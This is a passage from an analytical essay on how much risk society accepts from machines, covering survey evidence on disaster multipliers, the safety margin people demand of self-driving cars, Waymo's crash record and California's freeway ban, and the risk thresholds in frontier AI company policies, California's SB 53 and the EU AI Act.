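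These percentages don't show that most people share the models' assumption. Suppose all deaths count equally, but extinction brings an extra loss E, measured as a share of the world's population. The first difference is then 0.8 and the second is 0.2 + E. The majority, who think the first difference is greater, could still believe that extinction is up to 1.6 times as bad as the deaths alone. The experiment sets no upper limit for the minority who think the second is greater, so they could believe extinction is twice as bad or a billion times as bad.

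Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% among 185 Americans and 40% among 143 Chinese respondents. These figures don't measure acceptable risk, because people can find a risk unacceptable without ranking it above healthcare and poverty.

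The answers were also unstable. In the American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority, but 71% gave a required probability above their own estimate of the risk, so at least a third contradicted themselves. In a later experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered their median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5% but didn't change how they ranked extinction against other problems. Coleman and colleagues also taught people to multiply probabilities by consequences, which changed neither the required probability nor the ranking.

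### Small probabilities, framing and hypothetical choices

The amount people say they would pay to reduce a risk rises far less than in proportion to the size of the reduction. In a British survey from 1982, drivers said they would pay an average of about £44 for a car safety feature that cut their yearly risk of death by 2 in 100,000, and about £61 for one that cut it by 5 in 100,000. These answers imply values of £2.2 million and £1.2 million per death prevented. In a 1991 study, people said they would pay only about 20% more for a risk reduction three times as large.

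Surveys that ask what people would pay for safety are almost useless for very small risks, because people tend to offer similar amounts whatever the size of the reduction. If people offer £40 for any small improvement, a reduction of 1 in 100,000 implies that a life is worth £4 million, and a reduction of 1 in 10 million implies £400 million. In *On the contingent valuation of safety and the safety of contingent valuation* (Beattie, Covey and colleagues, 1998), respondents discussed the issues in groups before answering, but the problem remained. Describing the benefit as a number of deaths prevented, instead of a change in probability, made the problem slightly worse.

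Responses to large death tolls are similarly hard to interpret. People respond less and less to each additional death, which Rheinberger and Treich describe as "psychophysical numbing". A γ below 1 could therefore mean that people believe each extra death matters less, or that they can't picture the difference between 100 deaths and 1,000.

The wording of a choice can reverse which option most people prefer. Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When they offered a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose certainty. When they described the same options as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, 78% chose the gamble. In a later experiment that mentioned both the deaths and the people saved, 43% chose certainty. Most experiments on large accidents describe outcomes as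 deaths, which makes people more willing to gamble.

Because researchers can't run these experiments with real lives, one experiment used real money, and people paid more to insure against losses that struck individuals separately than against losses that struck everyone together. That fits the finding that people don't especially mind shared disasters, though losing money alongside strangers is very different from a city losing 1,000 people.

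### From multipliers to a risk limit

For ordinary accidents, the matching experiments support a multiplier of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 on the value of a statistical life, both for dread and for the number of people who die at once. Higher figures come from expert judgement, from HSE's cancer policy or from measuring dread separately from the size of the risk. Applied to the grid AI, which saves $1 billion a year and could kill 1,000 people, they change the break-even risk as follows, with each death priced at $10 million before the multiplier:

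| Multiplier | Basis | Highest yearly risk the AI accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Low end of the matching experiments | 1 in 8 |
| 1.2 | High end of the matching experiments | 1 in 12 |
| 2 | HSE's proposal for cancer | 1 in 20 |
| 2.8 | British Rail's experts | 1 in 28 |
| 8.65 | Dread of train accidents alone | 1 in 87 |

The multiplier would have to be 100,000 to reach the region's limit of 1 in a million. Either the limit is far stricter than these preferences justify, or the experiments fail to capture most of what people object to in a disaster of this size. The British studies don't show which is true, because the large accidents in them killed about 30 people at most.

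## Whether people demand that machines be safer than humans

The British experiments compared different kinds of accident, but people were driving the trains and cars in all of them. The public may hold an AI that replaces those people to a stricter standard. The safety ratio measures how many times safer than a human a machine must be before people accept it equally. Self-driving cars offer the best evidence, because researchers have surveyed the public about them and they now carry passengers without a driver in several American cities.

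### Reading a safety ratio from a survey

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. One group judged the risks of human-driven cars and a separate group judged the risks of self-driving cars, so no one was asked to compare the two. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and reanalysed the Chinese answers alongside the new ones.

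Respondents read some statistics about road casualties and then rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. For deaths, the risks ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million a year. The possible answers were "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept", and the researchers counted the last two as acceptance. They then fitted a line for each kind of car:

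share who accept = a − b × log(yearly risk)

To find the safety ratio, they chose a level of acceptance and read off the risk at which each line reached it. In South Korea, half of respondents accepted a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 from human drivers. For self-driving cars, the risk had to fall to about 1 in 455,000 before half accepted it, so the ratio at that point is about 4.5. The researchers repeated this for acceptance levels from 30% to 80% and averaged the results:

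| Harm | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

They summarise the result for deaths as a demand that self-driving cars be four to five times as safe.

This method can turn a modest difference of opinion into a large ratio. Suppose acceptance falls by 15 percentage points each time the risk grows tenfold, and is 10 points lower for self-driving cars than for human drivers at every level of risk. If 60% of people would accept a given risk from a human driver, 50% would accept it from a self-driving car, yet the ratio is 10^(10/15), or about 4.6.

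Liu and colleagues checked their result by asking 120 young Koreans how acceptable they found the risk of a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. The average rating was 4.61 on a ten-point scale, almost the same as the 4.62 an earlier group had given a human-driven taxi. This is consistent with people demanding that self-driving taxis be five times as safe, but the researchers didn't test ratios of three or ten. A self-driving taxi no safer than a human driver had already scored 4.01, so the ratings span too small a range to distinguish easily between ratios.

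### Respondents who rejected human driving too

Taken literally, the answers would also rule out ordinary cars. In South Korea, the actual yearly risk of dying on the road was about eight times the level that half of respondents would accept from human drivers. In China, it was about 90 times the level that half of respondents there would accept. To satisfy half of respondents, self-driving cars would have to be 38 times as safe as current traffic in South Korea and 376 times as safe in China.

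People in both countries still use the roads. Liu and colleagues suggest that people tolerate more risk than they call acceptable because they need to travel. The same is presumably true of the American respondents who, in 2013, wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer. Liu and colleagues also concede that many people struggle to interpret very small probabilities.

The ratios are more reliable than the levels. Korean respondents accepted nearly five times as much risk from human drivers as Chinese respondents did, yet the two groups' safety ratios for deaths were close. People probably misjudge tiny probabilities in similar ways for both kinds of car, so much of the error cancels when one answer is divided by the other.

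Liu, Wang and Vincent nevertheless use both kinds of figure in a scheme that resembles HSE's three regions. Under it, a self-driving car is unacceptable if it is no safer than a human driver, tolerable if it is four to five times as safe, and broadly acceptable if it is dozens to hundreds of times as safe. The last boundary is based on answers that would also rule out human driving. The researchers say the scheme isn't ready for regulators to apply.

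### Trust and fear

In two further experiments, Liu and colleagues found that trust explained people's demand for safer machines better than fear did. They asked 292 Chinese and 273 Korean students to imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver who had an average safety record or in a self-driving car with the same record.

The self-driving car scored much higher for fear and dread (6.4 against 3.5 out of ten in South Korea) and about a point lower for trust. Students also found its risk less acceptable. Lower trust was estimated to account for a statistically significant part of this difference in acceptability in both countries, while fear's estimated contribution was not significant in either. Fear mattered more for the Korean students' willingness to ride in the car, accounting for about 1.2 points of the drop, compared with 0.4 points for trust.

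People trusted the taxi that was five times as safe about as much as a human driver, but they still feared it more, rating their fear at 5.4 against 3.5 for the human. A designer may therefore get people to accept an AI's risk while they are still afraid of it.

Distrust in these experiments could also be disbelief. The students read that the car was as safe as an average driver, then rated how much they trusted its driving, so someone who doubted the claim would give a low score. Part of the safety ratio may therefore be an allowance for exaggerated safety claims, which people would make for any new product whose maker vouches for it. The experiments can't separate that from a dislike of machines. They also measured trust and acceptance at the same time, so they can't show that one caused the other.

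### Drivers who think they are better than average

American surveys point to another reason for the demand. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough? Psychological mechanisms underlying extreme safety demands for self-driving cars*, asked people how much safer than the average driver a car would have to be before they would ride in it. They expressed safety as the share of crashes the car would avoid, which converts to a safety ratio as follows:

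safety ratio = 1 / (1 − share of crashes avoided)

A car that avoids 10% of crashes has a ratio of 1.1. The ratio is 2 at 50%, 4 at 75% and 10 at 90%.

In a representative sample of 1,745 Americans, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of crashes. The median respondent thought that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as they did, which would make them about three times as safe as the average driver. People who rated their own driving as safer than the car's were much less likely to accept the car.

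Some respondents probably misread the scale. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many took "50% safer" to mean safer than half of all drivers, so in a second survey of 896 people they asked for a ranking among drivers instead. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. But the researchers introduced the question about self-driving cars by explaining safety as percentage cuts in the risk of death, so respondents may still have confused the two measures.

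A third study, with 1,925 online workers, also used rankings. On average, they wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver from a ride-hailing company to be safer than 68%. People therefore want much of this extra safety from human drivers too, and the machine accounts for the remaining 11 percentage points.

Half of these participants first read that most people overrate themselves. This lowered their rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and made them less strict about human drivers. It barely changed the standard they set for self-driving cars, even though overconfident people tend to demand safer ones.

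Most drivers can be safer than average if "average" means the mean crash rate. Suppose a tenth of drivers crash ten times as often as everyone else. The average crash rate is then 1.9 times that of the other 90%, who are almost twice as safe as average. This can't explain the answers in the second survey, where the median driver claimed a rank that only a quarter of drivers can hold. But it does give a sober, careful driver a good reason to refuse a car that is only 10% safer than the average for all drivers, including drunk ones.

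### Blame for machine errors

The evidence is mixed on whether people blame machines more than humans when something goes wrong, as they might if they demand more of machines. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people judged a crash more severe, and were less willing to accept it, when the car was self-driving. But Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about a pedestrian killed by a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine. When only one of them made an error, people blamed whichever had made it. When both did, people blamed the machine less than the human. The presence of a human whom people can hold responsible seems to matter, and a fully automatic system has no such human on board.

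People also react more strongly to harm from a product meant to protect them. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003), in which people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Participants also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm, so they gave up one percentage point of protection to avoid a risk a hundredth as large. Shariff and colleagues call this betrayal aversion and warn that companies risk provoking it when they market self-driving cars mainly on safety.

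An AI whose objective counts only deaths would choose the second vaccine whenever it prevented more deaths than it caused. If a designer wanted the AI to share the public's preference, they would have to penalize deaths the AI causes far more heavily than deaths it fails to prevent, and the AI would then pass up many chances to save lives.

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold et al., 2023) reports a smaller ratio from a survey of staff in a Danish radiology department, taken after a program that grades arthritis in knee X-rays misclassified its first patient. The staff would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI, a ratio of about 1.7. They were professionals in one department judging a low-risk task, and they could expect a colleague to notice many of the mistakes. The difference between this ratio and the ratio of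 five for cars suggests that no single multiplier applies to all machines.

### The record on city streets

Surveys from 2021 and earlier asked about cars that almost nobody had ridden in. Since then, Waymo, a sister company of Google, has built up a large record. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

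| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Safety ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 5.6 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 5.5 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 19 |

The last ratio is based on only about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The human injury figure is adjusted upward for unreported crashes, and that adjustment is uncertain. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' reservation that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

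An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, so the human rate was about 3.2 times as high. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate was 81% lower, which makes the human rate about 5 times as high.

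For all reportable crashes, the human rate was about 4 times Waymo's in Phoenix and 1.5 times in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than humans, though it had driven few miles there. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and no other company volunteers its mileage. The institute's president said the present system can't support continuous monitoring if driverless cars spread widely.

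In both analyses, Waymo's safety ratio for injuries exceeds the 2.4 and 4.0 in the Asian surveys. There isn't yet enough mileage to establish the same for deaths. American roads have about 37,000 deaths a year over some 3.2 trillion miles, or roughly one per 86 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. If a fleet drove that far without a death, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate was below one per 90 million miles, which is about the human rate. Confirming that it was five times as safe as human drivers would take about 1.3 billion miles without a death.

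Many passengers have ridden in robotaxis without waiting for proof that they are safer than human drivers. Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

This growth in ridership is evidence of revealed preference, and it has the same weakness as evidence from wages in dangerous jobs. The people who ride are those who mind the risk least, or who find the cars cheap, quiet or convenient. Shariff and colleagues found a few such enthusiasts. Nineteen people said they would ride in a self-driving car even if it ranked among the worst drivers in the country, while only one said so of a human driver. Ridership also leaves out the pedestrians and cyclists who share the street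 with the cars and never agreed to the risk.

### California's freeway ban

Regulators represent those other people, and in November 2026 California's acted without waiting for a crash. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 5 November three Waymo cars entered a stretch of US Route 101 that was closed for construction. In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety".

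Paoletto (2026) reports Waymo's reply in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. The department objected that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the company had taken corrective action. Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before freeway rides can resume. The company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California halt was the state's second of the year.

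The ban is compatible with officials having considered the cars' good safety record, because Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. A low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of how a car will behave at 65 miles an hour when it meets a road crew. The department also left the city service running, so it restricted the activity where the evidence was weak and the failure had recurred.

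The ban also fits what Slovic and colleagues found about accidents as warnings, since cars that keep driving into closed work zones after a fix suggest that their makers don't fully understand them.

### Safety standards in law

Legislators have mostly chosen standards below the ratios in the surveys. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and road safety will improve. The required ratio is therefore at least 1 against a good driver. In the earlier example, where a tenth of drivers cause most of the crashes, a vehicle as safe as the careful majority would have a ratio of 1.9 against the average driver.

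The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles leave manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria, using accident data and the performance of careful human drivers where available. The rules give an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Aviation regulators allowed serious accidents from system failures at the same hourly rate, though an airliner usually carries far more people than a car. According to Shariff and colleagues, a German government ethics commission said in 2017 that self-driving cars should be demonstrably safer than human drivers, but it did not say by how much.

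All of these standards require far less than a car four to five times as safe as the average driver. Liu and colleagues warned that a law requiring cars to be only as safe as human drivers would erode public support. The growth in ridership gives little sign of that so far, but Waymo's cars have been much safer than such laws require, so the prediction hasn't really been tested.

### The cost of waiting for safer machines

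A strict safety standard for self-driving cars can lead to more deaths, because people keep driving themselves until the cars meet it. In a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over 30 years, allowing them earlier saved hundreds of thousands more lives in many scenarios, and over half a million in some. Earlier use saves some lives immediately, and the cars also improve faster because they gather experience on real roads.

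A simplified example shows how much depends on that second effect. Suppose self-driving cars would do a tenth of American driving, a share that now kills about 3,700 people a year. If they start out 10% safer than human drivers and improve steadily to 90% safer over ten years, they save 18,500 lives in those years. Suppose a country that waits needs 15 years of private testing to reach the same 90%. The early starter saves another 16,650 lives in the five years before the other country begins, for a total of about 35,000. Cars that are 10% safer would save only about 370 lives in the first year, so the case for starting that early rests mostly on the improvement that follows.

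Critics reply that people may not tolerate the early crashes. Even if these cars were 10% safer than human drivers, they would still kill more than 3,000 people in their first year. Shariff and colleagues point out that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% to 73% between October 2017 and April 2018, a period with highly publicised deaths involving Tesla and Uber vehicles. Some people also attacked self-driving cars.

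In the example, suppose a backlash ends the early programme after two years, when it has saved about 1,300 lives. Once cars are 90% safer, each year without them means 3,330 more deaths, so the early start does more harm than good if the backlash delays the later rollout by more than five months. If a backlash would cause a ten-year delay, the early start saves more lives on average as long as the chance of a backlash is below about 52%.

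Nobody knows how likely that is. The polls from 2018 show that deaths can increase fear, but Waymo's ridership later grew fifty-fold, so the fear either did not last or did not stop enough people. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that nervous passengers often become comfortable soon after getting in. Kalra and Groves accept that the public doesn't reason in purely utilitarian terms. Liu and colleagues suggest a compromise, admitting that waiting until the cars are four to five times as safe as human drivers could deprive them of the experience they need to become that safe.

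The argument for early deployment also depends on being able to learn from failures, which may be impossible after a catastrophe. The number of lives that early deployment saves on the roads is therefore a poor guide to how many it would save elsewhere.

### Bias and good reasons for a stricter standard

Some of the demand for safer machines looks like bias. People who learned that they had overrated their own driving still wanted a self-driving car to be as safe as they had wanted before, and study participants accepted less protection to avoid a vaccine that might itself harm them. But even an unbiased public could want a machine to be safer than the human it replaces.

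One reason is that copies of a machine can fail together. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, whereas three Waymos entered the same closed road. Paoletto also mentions Waymo cars that stopped at intersections during a power outage, when a city most needs its streets clear. A fleet could be five times as safe as human drivers over an ordinary year and then cause a thousand crashes in an afternoon after a faulty update. Requiring a higher safety ratio doesn't protect well against this, because it limits the average crash rate. Limiting how many cars can fail at once, or requiring updates to go to a few cars first, would address the danger directly.

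Unclear liability is another reason to demand more safety in advance from machines than from people. A person hit by a careless driver knows whom to sue, and the police know whom to charge. If nobody clearly answers for a machine, victims may go without compensation and the maker has less reason to be careful. Legislators can remove this argument for a stricter standard by assigning responsibility. The British Act makes a company answerable for how an authorised vehicle drives, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most of what the car does while it drives itself.

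People also object to risks that others impose on them. Pedestrians haven't consented to either driverless cars or human drivers, so lack of consent alone can't justify a higher standard for the machine. The objection is stronger if the machine shifts danger from one group to another. For example, driverless cars could halve total deaths by protecting their passengers but kill more cyclists. Waymo's figures show no sign of this on city streets, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. The objection is much stronger for an AI that runs a power grid, where the utility might get the savings while residents bear the danger.

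The last reason is that the evidence is uncertain. If the data could be wrong by a factor of 2.5 in either direction, a regulator who wants to be confident that a machine is at least as safe as a human has to demand an estimate that it is 2.5 times as safe. The regulator is still only requiring the machine to match human safety, and the margin allows for error in the estimate. That margin should shrink as evidence accumulates, and it would have to be wider where a company supplies its own figures and nobody can check them.

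These reasons don't explain the survey results very well. The questions gave respondents the level of risk as a fact, so uncertain evidence should have made no difference unless respondents disbelieved the stated level. The researchers also didn't vary who was liable or whether the cars could fail together. A survey that varied these conditions could show how much the ratio shrinks when the good reasons for it are removed. A designer needs that number more than another estimate of the total ratio.

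### From a safety ratio to a threshold

A safety ratio, s, gives a risk threshold only in combination with a human failure rate:

highest permitted risk = human risk / s

Requiring the grid AI to be five times safer than human operators matches the region's limit of 1 in a million a year only if the operators' own chance of causing the disaster is 1 in 200,000 a year. If their chance is 1 in 1,000, the same requirement allows the AI a chance of 1 in 5,000. Car crashes are common enough that researchers can measure the human rate city by city, but a blackout that kills 1,000 people is so rare that no operator has a meaningful record of causing one.

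If the ratio is above 1, the quantilizer alone is also not enough, because it is never guaranteed to cause less harm than the human operators it imitates.

The surveys also cover nothing more severe than individual deaths, expressed as one death per a given number of inhabitants. In both countries, the ratio was higher for deaths than for injuries, so it might rise further for disasters, but the surveys contain no data from which to extrapolate. If only an AI could cause a harm, the human risk is zero, so the formula permits no AI risk, whatever the ratio. Huemer showed that such an absolute ban is unworkable.

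## The risk limits stated for frontier AI

Researchers can compare driverless cars with the safety record of human drivers, but they have no similar record for catastrophes caused by the most capable AI systems. Direct evidence of how much of that risk people would tolerate comes from an expert survey, opinion polls, companies' safety policies and actions, and two sets of legal rules, and almost none of it includes a probability.

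### What experts want from a threshold

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the first expert survey on the subject, run jointly by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of respondents came from each of academia, government, business and civil society, and nearly a third lived in the United States. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In a separate public consultation, 45 people submitted written comments.

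Respondents agreed most about procedure. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.56 on average) and thought conflicts of interest could influence the choice of threshold (1.54). They strongly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics and the people affected (1.08). They also supported each part of a scheme like HSE's three regions (0.90 to 1.25).

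Respondents were much less sure how to set the threshold. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis each got lukewarm support, with average scores between 0.59 and 0.63. Revealed preferences, such as the risk people accept when they drive, averaged −0.02. Many respondents probably had no strong view on revealed preferences, rather than being split for and against, because the statement isn't among the five that divided them most. The average was exactly 0 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block deployment, mainly because respondents distrusted current risk estimates. One person in the consultation wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

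Schuett and colleagues asked survey respondents how to choose a limit, but not what the limit should be or whether thresholds are a good idea. They acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. Respondents from companies, a small group, were less supportive than the rest of basing capability limits on an unacceptable level of risk (−0.08 against 0.70).

### Polls on acceptable risk

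Most polls about AI catastrophe measure worry, perceived likelihood or support for a policy. They don't show how much risk people would tolerate, because the same answer could come from someone who accepts a risk of 1 in 100 or someone who accepts only 1 in a billion. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% in favour of independent safety standards for AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, cites a March 2025 poll in which 37% worried that AI could end the human race. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten want AI kept under human control, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

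A September 2026 poll by Public First for Politico asked Americans about the trade-off between making AI safer and keeping the country's lead. According to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37% would take the risk to keep the lead. Asked about more advanced systems, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue.

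But those 37% may not be willing to accept a large risk. In the same poll, 15% thought the risk that AI destroys humanity was small, 7% thought there was none, and about 15% gave no answer. These groups also add up to 37%, so everyone who chose the lead might not believe the danger is serious. To learn what risk people tolerate, the pollster would have to give them a probability and ask whether they accept it. That would also test Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% risk.

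In one informal poll on an online forum, the median answer was that a 1% chance of doom is enough to make developing human-level AI unacceptable. But only five to seven people answered, all of them self-selected, and many participants in the forum already cared about extinction risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how unusual such a group can be. The median audience member at a Harvard event put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 40–60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who had answered a similar question. Differences in wording and timing explain some of the gap, but people who seek out a discussion of AI catastrophe are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks.

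### Capability thresholds

Companies mostly publish capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards or a pause. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) collected the thresholds for cyberattacks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. OpenAI's highest level includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Amazon's threshold describes a model that would let someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. Magic, a smaller developer, gives some figures, such as a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws. Google's threshold refers to enough help with major attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", but leaves both the help and the harm undefined. Jackson and colleagues conclude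 that many of these thresholds are only weakly connected to evidence.

Even a precise capability threshold doesn't determine how large the risk is. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies mostly consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and give much less attention to how likely that harm is. Suppose ten groups a year try to build a biological weapon, and a model would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000 if the group could use it. If the company's safeguards stop 99% of the groups from using the model, it adds about 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of an attack. If they stop only 90%, the same model adds 1 in 1,000.

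As a remedy, Koessler and colleagues propose running this calculation backwards. The company or regulator first chooses an acceptable probability, such as an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. With ten groups and safeguards that stop 99% of them, the model may raise a group's chance of success by at most 1 in 1,000, and that becomes the capability threshold. Researchers can then look for signs that a model has reached it, for example by comparing how well volunteers do on a related but harmless task with and without the model. A difference of 1 in 1,000 is far too small to detect with a few dozen volunteers, so experts would still have to judge how test results relate to real-world success.

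### Scores for the company frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they tolerate. Meta scored highest, at 22%, for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. OpenAI scored 16% and xAI 13%, partly for saying how large a harm they have in mind. No company gave a probability for the harm or described how it chose its tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside or public advice on that choice. Google DeepMind expressly declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers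 didn't intend.

These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The scorers work at SaferAI, whose researchers also helped to write the framework behind the criteria, so a low score partly reflects SaferAI's own view of good practice, although anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability. Nine months later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) still described the industry's thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

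### Marginal risk

Some companies judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk under some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers use several baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

The idea behind this is sensible, since withholding a new model protects nobody if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. European transport regulation has a related principle that a new system may introduce no more risk than the best existing ones.

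The transport principle, however, doesn't let risk rise. A company that allows itself a small increase over the risk of a rival's model raises the baseline for the next company. Suppose the yearly risk of a disaster starts at 1 in 10,000, and each company's rule lets a new release raise the current risk by a fifth. If every release adds the full fifth, the risk passes 1 in 1,000 after 13 releases, although every company has followed its rule. Ziosi and colleagues warn that absolute risk could grow this way without anyone noticing.

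Marginal risk is also a misleading measure when two companies do the same dangerous thing. If each offers a model that gives attackers a 1 in 100 chance per year of causing a disaster, and attackers need only one of the models, then withdrawing either one alone changes nothing. Each model therefore has a marginal risk of zero, even though together they create the entire 1 in 100 risk. Stelling and colleagues found clauses that allow this reasoning in the policies of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

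### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Jackson and colleagues summarise its definition of catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. (The statute also counts serious injuries.) Britain's HSE uses almost the same death toll for major industrial sites, but HSE adds a frequency:

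| Source | Size of harm | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Not stated |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Not stated |
| HSE | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 a year |

SB 53 lets each developer decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though vague commitments are harder to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that it also remains unclear what counts as a violation.

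The EU's rules are broader and require more. The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the definition doesn't depend on a death toll. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a code of practice. The code requires them to set criteria for acceptable risk, apply those criteria with a safety margin, and report their reasons for going ahead. If the risk is unacceptable, they must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it.

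But the companies still choose the criteria, and the code lets them express risk in words such as "moderate", which makes the safety margin hard to apply. If a company's estimates could be ten times too low, a limit of 1 in 10,000 means stopping at an estimated 1 in 100,000, but a limit of "moderate" can't be adjusted by a factor of ten. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave the margin out. The code also calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it never defines them.

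### The case for and against stating a probability

Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit stated as a probability of harm would improve on one stated as a capability, because a capability may turn out to be harmless. A probability also uses the same units for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a company can see when it is spending heavily on the smaller danger. It leaves developers free to find cheaper or better safeguards. Perhaps most importantly, a company that commits to a number in advance can't estimate the risk of its finished model and then decide that this much is fine.

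Their main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks well. Past incidents provide little data, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them. A general-purpose model also has many different effects, and a regulator would have to decide which of them are the developer's responsibility. People also disagree about how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor, although developers already settle such questions implicitly whenever they release a model.

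When the limit is fixed, a company may also be tempted to lower its risk estimate because it can't raise the limit. One safeguard they suggest is to have different people estimate each step towards a disaster, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the result. This works only if the assessors are independent of the company. If five assessors each halve their estimates to please the same employer, the combined probability is 32 times too low.

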